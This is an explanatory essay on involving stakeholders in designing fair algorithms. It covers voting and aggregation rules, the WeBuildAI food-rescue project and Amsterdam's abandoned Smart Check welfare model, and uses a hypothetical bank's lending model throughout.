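If the data scientists say that dropping postcodes would lead to many more bad loans and the debt advisers doubt it, they disagree about a fact. The bank can run the model on past applications with and without postcodes and show everyone the results. Some factual disagreements are about what other people want. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to charities. Its staff commonly assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys. *WeBuildAI* reports that some did, but others gave the charities' needs as much weight as their own travel time. One employee then wondered whether she had been hearing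 only from the volunteers who complained.

People can agree on all the facts and still want different things. If the bank lends more freely, applicants it now refuses gain, but existing borrowers may pay higher rates. Bargaining might settle this conflict, though more research won't. The bank could phase in the change, have its shareholders bear part of the cost or limit how much anyone's rate can rise.

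Stakeholders can also state their interests as if they were facts. A data scientist who says that removing postcodes "isn't feasible" may mean that it isn't feasible before the launch date. Findlay and Seah (2020), in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, quote a workshop participant who called meeting the terms of a client's contract "the number one thing that is driving choices".

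Other people think it wrong to judge anyone by their neighbours' debts, even if the prediction is accurate and nobody pays more. Neither testing nor bargaining resolves their objection, and offering them money may offend them. The committee has to hear their reasons, decide, and explain its decision to those whose view it rejects.

Asking people what would change their mind is a simple way to tell these disagreements apart. An applicant who would accept the use of postcodes if the bank proved they were accurate has a factual objection. If a lower rate would satisfy her, her objection is about interests. If neither would, her objection is probably about values. Many objections are mixtures, so it makes sense to check the facts first, which is usually the easiest step and may leave less to argue about.

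### One hundred people and three different winners

Suppose the bank has done all this and can afford one of three changes this year:

- X: drop postcodes from the model
- Y: equalise approval between recent arrivals and other applicants, among those who would repay
- Z: have a member of staff review every refusal

The bank promised to drop postcodes if most participants objected, but only 41.5% of applicants did in the survey example, so the choice is still open. It asks 100 people to rank the options:

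| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | X | Y | Z |
| 35 | Z | Y | X |
| 20 | Y | Z | X |

The bank needs an aggregation rule to turn these rankings into a choice. The simplest rule is to count first choices, and under it X wins with 45.

Under a Borda count, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. X gets 45 × 2 = 90 points, Z gets (35 × 2) + 20 = 90, and Y wins with 45 + 35 + (20 × 2) = 120.

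In an instant runoff, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. Y drops out with 20, and all 20 votes go to Z, which beats X by 55 to 45.

Each option therefore wins under one of the rules, although people's rankings stay the same. X wins on first choices even though 55 people rank it last. Z wins the runoff even though 65 people prefer Y to Z. I think Y has the best claim, because it would beat either rival in a straight vote, X by 55 to 45 and Z by 65 to 35. Such an option doesn't always exist. Baum describes Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters rank three options so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

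Whoever writes the list of options can also affect the result. Suppose the bank adds a weaker version of X, dropping postcodes only for first-time applicants, and everyone ranks it immediately below X. With four options, a first choice earns three points. X now gets (45 × 3) + 35 + 20 = 190 points and Y gets 45 + (35 × 2) + (20 × 3) = 175, so adding an option that nobody ranks first makes X win the Borda count.

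A different weakness of the runoff is that people can get a better result by lying about their first choice. The 45 people who like X best end up with Z, their last choice. If 13 of them had pretended to prefer Y, X would have dropped out with 32 votes, and Y would have beaten Z by 65 to 35.

The bank should choose its rule for combining rankings and settle its list of options before it sees any rankings. Afterwards it should publish the rankings and check whether other rules produce the same winner. If they don't, the committee can still choose Y, but it shouldn't announce that "customers chose Y" without saying that the result depends on the rule.

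### Which rules protect a minority

With only two options, all three rules amount to a majority vote, so a group with 5% of the votes loses whenever everyone else prefers the other option.

A Borda count gives a minority some protection if the list includes a compromise. Suppose 60 people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A has a majority of first choices, but B wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120 because nobody ranks it last. Without B on the list, A would win and the 40 would get their last choice.

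No rule can divide a single choice in proportion to people's support, because only one option can win. Proportional rules become useful when an organisation makes many decisions or ranks many cases. AI projects often make such decisions or rankings by estimating how much weight each person gives each feature, averaging the weights and applying the average to every case.

Averaging sounds fair to everyone, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it shortchanges minorities. They treat each group's weights as an arrow whose direction represents what the group cares about. If the cases are spread evenly in all directions, then among the cases on which the groups disagree,

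share the minority wins = angle between the average and the majority's arrow ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows

Averaging gives the least to the people who disagree most with the majority. If a minority makes up 30% of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputed cases. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average lies only 19 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 13%. If the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority never wins.

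Feffer and colleagues also found that groups can gain by misreporting their weights. Whenever this misreporting settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every disputed case. One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. This would be proportional in the long run and would give nobody a reason to lie, but a bank would struggle to justify the random selection to a regulator.

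Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a less drastic remedy, the angular mean, which averages the directions of the arrows. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of disputed cases. For any number of groups, they prove that the resulting rankings agree, on average over time, with each group's own rankings on at least that group's proportional share of comparisons. The proof assumes evenly spread cases, but the method also worked in their tests on uneven ones.

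They also tested Proportional Sequential Borda, which fills a ranking one place at a time. The Borda winner takes first place, and the people whose points put it there lose some of their influence over the next place.

Baharav and colleagues compared five methods of combining people's views about self-driving cars, kidney donation and the food deliveries in Pittsburgh. A score of 1 meant that the worst-treated person got a proportional share of agreement. On the original data, people's views were similar and all five methods scored far above 1. The researchers then kept only the two features that divided people most. Averaging fell to 0.3 on the kidney data. Across all three datasets, the angular mean scored at least 1.9 and Proportional Sequential Borda at least 5.7. An ordinary Borda count passed that test but often fell below 1 in a harsher test with a few sharply separated groups.

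The kidney data covered 404 people, so each was entitled to only 1/404 of the agreement. A score of 0.3 means that averaging gave at least one person less than a third of even that small share.

The choice of rule therefore matters most where the map shows strong, opposing views. When a single decision, such as whether to use postcodes, could seriously harm a small group, that group needs some limit on what the majority may decide, because a better formula for combining views won't be enough to protect it.

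### WeBuildAI, where people's models vote

The food delivery project is still one of the fullest examples of a system that combines views in this way. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue were matching donations to charities by hand, sometimes 100 or more a day, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the food, largely because dispatchers chose what was convenient. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend a charity for each donation, but its staff were unsure how to balance the charities' needs against the length of the journey.

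Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three staff, eight people from charities, six volunteers and six donors. They counted a couple who took part together as one participant. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions, which took place over a year.

Participants first made pairwise choices. They saw two invented charities that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and said which should get the food. Each answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour, and 13 people later answered 50 to 100 more. Software used the answers to estimate the weights in a formula for each person:

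score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

The formula allows for some randomness in people's choices, so one inconsistent answer does little damage.

Participants could also write a rule by giving points to each feature. Fifteen people compared their rule with the model trained on their choices, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the trained models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average and the written rules 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had reported roughly 90% from an earlier stage of the project. For one volunteer, the trained model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, and she chose her written rule.

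Accuracy wasn't everyone's main concern. The trained model correctly predicted 90% of one charity manager's answers and his written rule predicted 76%, but he kept the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles. A dispatcher's written rule favoured poorer areas, but her answers about particular charities favoured short journeys. She chose the trained model because she found it more realistic. What she seemed to believe depended partly on the method, and a bank that used only one method would have missed the difference.

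For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible charities, and a Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three employees and eight charity representatives, each employee had about 15% of the votes and each representative 3%. Participants favoured staff because they knew the whole operation, but this gave three people nearly as many votes as the other 20 combined.

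The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers' decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (Gini index, 0 is equal and 100 most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of food going to the half of charities that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the charity's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical journey | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

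The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without lengthening the journeys. But this was a simulation, so no volunteer had to accept a trip and no charity could turn food away. The results also don't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing charities at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32, and an algorithm the researchers designed alone that gave some weight to need and distance might have done just as well.

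Participation seemed to affect how people felt. All the participants said that taking part made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer, and they liked that a human dispatcher would make the final choice from 12 recommendations. Their approval of the Borda count is less informative, because three people had trouble thinking of an alternative. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

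The method has had some influence. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute parts of an AI system could govern it by a similar vote, but doesn't put this into practice. A bank shouldn't let participants' models vote on individual loans, because each model could bring its owner's prejudices into the decision. It could instead use the models to find where applicants and staff disagree, and to check whether people's stated principles match their choices.

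### Why agreement might make a rule fair

If everyone the bank consulted had agreed on Y, some philosophers would say that their agreement does much to make Y fair. Curto and Comim borrow the philosopher Adela Cortina's idea of fairness as an agreement people could reach through dialogue that truly took them into account. On this view, the dialogue helps make the rule fair, rather than revealing a fair rule that already exists.

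The proposed Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness has nine stages, numbered from zero. At stage zero, the organisation identifies everyone the system affects and agrees with them on its fairness objectives. They can also conclude that the system should not be built. The next three stages cover users' needs, the risks of bias and the design, with stakeholders joining the design sessions. The team then checks the data, programs the model and tests it with users' feedback. The last two stages are the launch, with published measures of the system's effects, and monitoring, which can lead to the agreement being reopened.

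One argument for involving applicants in setting lending rules is based on consent. An applicant has more reason to accept a refusal under a rule she helped to write than under one a bank imposed on her. But consent requires a real alternative, and someone who needs £3,000 by Friday may agree to almost any terms. A panel of 18 people also can't consent for the thousands of applicants who never met them.

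Curto and Comim acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their process in practice. They require any agreement reached through dialogue to stay within the law and, at a minimum, to satisfy demographic parity and "negative dominance". Their example of negative dominance is that Black applicants should not make up most of the people an employer rejects.

A minimum like this is necessary, but this one has problems. If 70% of applicants belong to one group and the employer rejects every group at the same rate, 70% of the rejected applicants will still come from that group. Demographic parity also conflicts with other definitions of fairness, and few participants in the lending studies chose it. Making it compulsory decides in advance one of the main questions the dialogue was supposed to answer.

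### Who counts, how to measure and how to combine

Baum objects that society has no single set of views for a developer to find. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how the developer measures them (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation), and Baum argues that someone has to settle all three before the process starts. For example, only men could vote in the elections that first gave women in the United States the vote.

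The bank faces the same choices. Cheap loans may win if it counts only borrowers' views, but reviews may win if it also counts those of refused applicants. The bank must also decide how to measure people's views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked for her views would learn to save energy. Likewise, an applicant may tell the bank that using postcodes is unfair and then choose the cheaper loan that uses them. Finally, the bank must decide how to combine the views, since the 100 rankings produced three different winners depending on how they were counted.

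In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum) conclude that combining people's views moves moral commitments somewhere less visible rather than avoiding them. They are right, and a bank that presents a vote as neutral is therefore mistaken. This doesn't show that asking people is pointless, because a bank that asks nobody has also decided whose views count, namely only its own.

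### Prejudice, low expectations and people who aren't there

Agreement can also go wrong in ways that no choice of voting rule will fix.

Prejudice is the most obvious reason not to treat the majority view as fair. If 60 of 100 respondents wanted the bank to charge foreign-born applicants more, their majority wouldn't make it fair. Curto and Comim hope that dialogue will expose prejudices, which they describe as mistaken generalisations. It may sometimes do so, but Baum points out that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. Excluding prejudiced people is also risky, because someone has to decide who they are, and past societies have made terrible decisions about who was unfit to take part.

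People may also expect too little. If a woman who has been refused ten times calls a quick, polite refusal fair, she may only mean that the others were worse. The research on prices found that people can come to accept terms they once thought unfair. An organisation can exploit this by making a bad practice normal and then asking whether people mind. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum discusses such attempts to change the views that a system will later combine, and argues that ethics has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

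Finally, some of the people affected are absent. Lee and colleagues did not include the people who ate the donated food. These recipients knew little about the deliveries because the charities rarely told them where the food came from, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Charity staff spoke on their behalf. In the bank's case, those absent include future applicants and people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Someone can represent them, but Baum notes that the organiser then has to choose the representative and decide how to find out what they would want.

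### Rights, reasons and reflective equilibrium

One reply is to treat rights as limits. The bank would never put a higher rate for foreign-born applicants to a vote, however many people wanted it. Discrimination law supplies some of these limits, but the law can change, as American lending rules recently did, so a bank should also write down limits of its own. For example, it could promise every refused applicant an explanation and a way to correct wrong data. Limits also protect people who never attended a workshop, including future applicants. People will disagree about where the limits belong, but they may agree more easily on a short list of things nobody should suffer than on a complete theory of fairness.

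The committee can also give more weight to reasons than to the number of people on each side. Suppose 99 people are happy for the bank to review refusals by phone and one points out that deaf applicants couldn't use the service. The bank should change the plan, because the objection is true, the harm is serious and the 99 probably haven't thought of it. The committee can test a reason by asking whether the facts support it, whether its supporters would apply it to similar cases, and whether they could honestly give it to the person who loses. "I don't want people like that getting loans" fails the last test. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss limiting participation to what "public reason" allows, meaning principles that everyone could accept, though they admit that setting the boundary is difficult.

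The committee must still judge which reasons are good, and it may prefer those that suit the bank. Adding an outside member with no stake in the bank's profits would help, and so would publishing the reasons the committee rejected.

A third reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. One volunteer in the Pittsburgh project first favoured large charities in some cases and small ones in others. When she wrote her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then tested that principle on new cases. At the bank, someone who accepts postcodes because "accurate information is fair" could ask herself whether she would also accept browsing history if it were equally accurate. If not, she has to change the principle or her view of one of the cases. The exercise can also help with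 low expectations, provided people see examples of better treatment.

Baum doubts that careful reflection always improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. People can also make their views consistent while keeping a prejudice. Removing contradictions through reflective equilibrium is worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining views are fair.

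Agreement is good evidence that a rule is fair when the people affected took part, understood the alternatives and could have said no, and it gives the losers a better reason to accept the result. But agreement alone doesn't make a rule fair, and it is much weaker evidence when the people who bear the harm are few, absent or used to worse treatment.

### From a judgement to a decision people can check

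Suppose the committee chooses Y. The Borda count supports that choice, and there is a further reason for it: refusing recent arrivals who would have repaid harms them and loses the bank good customers. The bank now has to state the judgement precisely enough that someone could tell if it has failed.

The bank could make "treat recent arrivals fairly" precise by requiring that, among applicants who would repay, the approval rate for people who have lived in the country for less than three years be within five percentage points of the rate for everyone else, measured over a year. With 200 recent arrivals who would repay, the margin of error on their approval rate alone is about five points, so the bank would struggle to enforce a stricter limit. The bank could estimate which refused applicants would have repaid, or approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether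 they repay.

The bank then needs to change the design to meet the criterion. Lowering the cut-off for recent arrivals would be quickest, but it would treat applicants differently because of their group and may be unlawful. A better first step is to improve the data. The bank could accept overseas credit histories and records of rent payments. Americans rated rent payment records the fairest of the listed items for a lender to use.

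The bank can also use the reasons on the map to keep parts of the options it didn't choose. Many people wanted staff to review refusals because a person might spot a mistake. The bank may not be able to afford to review every refusal, but it could review those where the applicant says the data are wrong. People who wanted a chance to explain a gap in their income would still be disappointed, and the bank should say so.

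For each view it rejects, the bank should keep a written record of who held the view, their reasons, why it decided otherwise and what would change its mind. The record on postcodes might read:

> We have decided to keep using postcodes this year. In our survey, 70% of recent arrivals and 40% of other applicants objected. Their main reason was that people often cannot choose where they live and have no control over their neighbours' debts. We think this is a serious objection, but we rejected it because, in our tests, a model without postcodes exceeded the board's limit on bad loans. Four of the 12 panel members thought the limit was too strict, but the board did not change it. We will test the model without postcodes again by next May, and will stop using them if it stays within the limit. The credit risk committee made this decision on 14 May.

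People who held the rejected view should see a draft, because the bank may have made their argument sound weaker than it was. The entry above also records that the board refused to reconsider its limit, so critics know where to direct their next complaint.

Participants may want to know what happened to their own votes. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for choosing which projects to fund, in which each participant has a virtual budget. Afterwards, each gets a "voting receipt" showing how their budget was spent. The bank could send something similar to each of its 100 respondents. A person who ranked Z first would learn that Z tied for last place on the Borda count, that it would have won an instant runoff, and why the bank, before anyone voted, had chosen the Borda count.

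## Checking whether engagement changed the system

The bank's record of accepted and rejected advice shows what it decided, but not whether its model now treats anyone differently. Finding out requires comparing what participants asked for with what the organisation built and what happened to applicants afterwards. Outsiders can make much of this comparison for Smart Check, the welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned, because the city released the model's code and ran journalists' tests on its data.

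### Smart Check and the advice to stop it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. The city started designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in MIT Technology Review, Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) report that more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, and that the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. Officials also wanted to keep people out of debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

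The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the cut-off for further investigation as 0.56. No one lost benefits because of a high score alone. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could have learned caseworkers' past mistakes.

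The city's own account, *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), is titled with the project's Dutch name. According to this account, the team presented the model to the Participation Council at the end of 2021. The council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It thought that treating age and other variables as signs of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregular applications, and using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

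The team removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and reduced the total number, but continued the project. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it. The council stopped taking part after about six months.

### Bias before and during the pilot

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is not one of the eight metrics from the first section:

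false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

Someone is "wrongly flagged" if their application turns out not to need investigation. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures would have given different results, as Lighthouse Reports shows for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
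|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city argued that the last measure is about how efficient the predictions are, not how they affect vulnerable groups.

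These results came from a test on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The team then tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

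The next table shows which group each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| Process | Nationality | Sex | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women | No result |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% | Full-time parents |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men | Full-time parents, by more than before |
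| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% | Applicants with children |

The results for parents come from the journalists. A city spokesperson told them that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The team had corrected for nationality alone, and the correction made the model worse for parents. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had warned of a related problem before the pilot, writing that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women.

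The training data explains part of the pilot's failure. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will flag too many applicants unless someone raises the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

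### Where the accounts disagree

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the share uncovering a problem barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with fewer false positives. For example, if caseworkers send 100 applications to investigators and half have nothing wrong with them, they wrongly flag 50 people. A model that sends 120 with the same success rate wrongly flags 60.

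It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register describes staff checking the model's label afterwards, which may be what Guo and colleagues meant. But an employee who has already seen the label isn't making an independent judgement. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison with caseworkers must rely on earlier applications, which may have differed from those the model screened.

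Lighthouse Reports seems more reliable on performance than the city's page because it published its code and data, while the city's page is a short summary mainly about citizen participation. Guo and colleagues do not provide an independent check, because MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports investigated together. Both also relied on totals calculated by city officials, who could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

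Both accounts could be right about bias. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for its 22% figure for women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a share 22% higher would be 12.2% of the women. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, so the city could reasonably call it inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many applications as it tested. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months.

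Accounts of the pilot differ even on its dates. It ran from April to August 2023 according to Openresearch.amsterdam, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. Openresearch.amsterdam also dates a committee's discussion of the final evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot started, but its own sequence of events places the discussion in February 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in the fall of 2024, but the other accounts agree on November 2023. A reviewer should therefore, where possible, build the timeline from letters and minutes written at the time.

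### Whether the council was heard or overruled

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The elected city council accepted his decision the following April.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project. By this account, the Participation Council identified variables that could discriminate, the team removed them, and the politicians who ended the project shared the council's concerns. The council also foresaw the outcome. Council member Anke van der Vliet told Guo and colleagues that the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed a pilot.

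The engagement looks less effective given that the council's main advice was to stop, and the city continued for another 20 months. It changed course only when the pilot's results came in. De Zwart had also recommended stopping earlier that November, so the council can't take sole credit for the decision. The council's forecast was right in general but not in detail, since it had objected to the use of age, while the pilot's reported biases concerned sex, nationality and parenthood.

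Each reading fits a different piece of the council's advice. The council influenced which variables the model used, but the city consulted it on whether to use a model at all and then overruled it. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check despite the council's objection. De Koning, for example, said of the reweighted model that the team could continue "because it was fair".

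The city could reply that elected officials may reject advice, and that de Koning doubted the council would ever have approved. Testing also usefully revealed that caseworkers were biased, but the city learned this from the earlier test, which had no consequences for applicants, so it did not need the pilot to find out.

### Tracing advice to decisions

A reviewer can start by matching each recommendation with what the organisation did and the reason it gave. For Smart Check, the result looks like this:

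| The council's point | What the city did | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the experiment | Continued to a pilot, then stopped in November 2023 | Continued because tests after reweighting looked fair; stopped because it could not rule out discrimination |
| Age and similar variables discriminate | Removed them | The council's advice |
| The use of personal data is disproportionate | Used fewer variables, but still scored every application | Better selection would mean fewer needless investigations |
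| The city lacks transparency and democratic control | Published a register entry in spring 2023; informed the elected council in March 2023 but did not ask it to vote | None reported |

The third reason doesn't quite answer the objection. The council was concerned about the privacy of everyone whose data the city processed, but the city replied by citing a benefit to the people it would no longer investigate.

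Counting the rows would be misleading, because three partial successes don't make up for rejecting the main recommendation. The table also can't show whether the team would have removed age anyway, and it omits influence that nobody wrote down, such as a manager dropping an idea because they expected the council to object.

Tracing whether engagement changed a system is much easier when the organisation keeps a record as it goes. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, a council of academic experts on algorithms, publishes an annual report on its meetings, advice, costs and follow-up. A city could publish a similar report on advice from benefit recipients.

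### Comparing the system before and after

To see what participants changed in the model itself, the reviewer needs a copy from before the engagement. The reviewer can then run the old and new versions on the same cases and count how many people in each group would get a different decision.

Lighthouse Reports made this comparison for the reweighting, using results for eight demographic characteristics on three datasets. But the city's own bias test led to the reweighting, not the council's advice. None of the accounts includes a similar comparison for the variables the council objected to, so it is impossible to tell how much removing them reduced bias. The bank could avoid this gap by saving its draft model the day before the first workshop.

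A comparison on past cases misses changes outside the model, such as a clearer refusal letter or a new right to a review. It may also fail to predict what happens in live use, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Asking participants whether the record is right

The reviewer should show participants the record and ask them separately whether it states their view accurately, whether they can name anything that changed because of their view, and whether they accept the reasons for rejecting the rest of what they said. The questions should be separate because someone who disagrees with a decision can still confirm that the bank described her argument fairly.

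In Amsterdam, this would have exposed a difference of opinion that the city's account leaves out. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that good explanations allowed the council to "participate meaningfully". Van der Vliet recalled, "We distrusted it from the start". De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. All three views could be sincere, but a reviewer who heard only from the project team would get a one-sided picture.

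Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. People can enjoy a well-run workshop that changes nothing about the system, or feel ignored even after most of their suggestions were adopted. Those who left in frustration are also the least likely to answer a satisfaction survey.

### Measuring again after launch

A fair model can still be part of an unfair process, because staff decide what to do with its output. Algorithm Audit, a European organisation that tests AI systems for bias, examined an entire checking process used by the Dutch government for differences by migration background. It looked at who was in the starting population, how the risk profile treated them, whom staff selected by hand, how far staff followed the algorithm, and who lodged objections. A bank could examine its loan process in the same way, from first enquiry to appeal.

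Checking whether engagement changed the system also requires continued measurement. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, comparing groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. According to the audit, there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems.

The reviewer should have staff check a random sample of cases the model did not flag, as well as the flagged ones. Otherwise nobody learns about the cases it should have flagged. Even a thorough audit leaves out people who never applied, and it can show that a gap has narrowed without showing why.

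Complaints are a poor substitute for this work. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the municipality of Amsterdam counted 301 complaints in three years about how its welfare department had treated people. Staff did not sort them any further, and since 2020 only four had the word "discrimination" in their description. An applicant whom a model wrongly selects may not know that a model was involved, so she has no reason to complain about it. Satisfaction surveys have a similar limit. In the city's survey of welfare applicants, 81% to 93% gave adequate or better scores for friendliness, respect and trust, but these questions didn't measure whether the city investigated the right people.

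None of these tests proves that participation improved a system. *Applied and Filtered* measures disparities, not the effect of consultation, and the WeBuildAI results came from a simulation. The bank could get better evidence by randomly assigning new applications to either the model the team originally planned or the version it revised after hearing from participants, but only if it thought both were lawful and safe. The experiment would show the effect of the participants' changes, but not whether specialists working alone would have thought of them too.

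### Reporting back to participants

The city was already closing down the Participation Council when a committee discussed Smart Check's final evaluation in February 2024. It had repealed the council's ordinance on 24 January, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). An organisation that has closed such a council can still write to the former members individually.

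The city set up a new advisory council a year later. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) requires the city to weigh the council's advice expressly if it arrives on time, but doesn't state a duty to reply with reasons. The council normally has six weeks to answer a request and can extend this once by four weeks, which is short for reviewing a complicated model. The ordinance also bars members of the old council so that other people get a turn, but this excludes those who know Smart Check best. An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), guarantees clients and their organisations at least six of up to 12 seats.

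Public records need updating as well. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers do and selecting cases better. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it ended the pilot.

A report to participants can fit on one page. The example below, with invented figures, is what the hypothetical bank might send a year after launch.

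| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| What you told us | Most recent arrivals objected to our using postcodes. Many of you wanted staff to review refusals. |
| What we decided | We kept postcodes. Staff now review a refusal if the applicant says our data are wrong. |
| Why | Without postcodes, the model exceeded the board's limit on bad loans. We could not afford to review every refusal. |
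| What changed | Among recent arrivals who would repay, approvals rose from 72% to 84%. The figure for other applicants stayed at 88%. Our target was a gap of no more than five points. |
| What we don't know | We had to estimate who would have repaid among the people we refused. |
| What went wrong | For six weeks, the review form did not work on mobile phones. We have written to the people affected. |
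| What happens next | We will test the model without postcodes again by May and send you the result. |
| How to correct us | If we have misstated your view, contact our outside reviewer by 30 June. We will publish your correction. |

The bank should also report back if it abandons the project. Managers are most likely to delete the "what went wrong" line, but participants have good reason to doubt a report that never lists anything there.

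### When to ask again

Whatever replaces an abandoned model also needs monitoring. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Guo and colleagues report that the city promised a study of human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times. The 2024 draft letter lists other safeguards, including training and a second employee who checks every decision on an application. But the city had measured the bias at an earlier step, when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. According to the letter, staff don't record applicants' religion or origin. This protects privacy but makes unequal treatment on those grounds harder to detect.

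For a system that stays in use, several events should prompt the organisation to consult people again:

- It wants to use the model for a new purpose, on new applicants or with a new kind of data.
- A gap between groups exceeds the agreed threshold, or reverses direction as it did in Amsterdam.
- The results reveal harm to a group that nobody consulted or tested, as happened with parents.
- Staff start overruling the model much more often, or almost never.
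- A reason for rejecting earlier advice no longer holds, for example because a model without postcodes now meets the board's limit.
- The law changes, or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

Some of these signs call for a quick repair before any discussion. If a gap widens because of a data error, the bank should correct the error and tell participants without waiting for a panel to meet. If it widens while the system is working as designed, people need to discuss whether they still accept the design. The bank should also schedule regular rounds in advance, say every two years, because gradual changes may never produce any of these signs.
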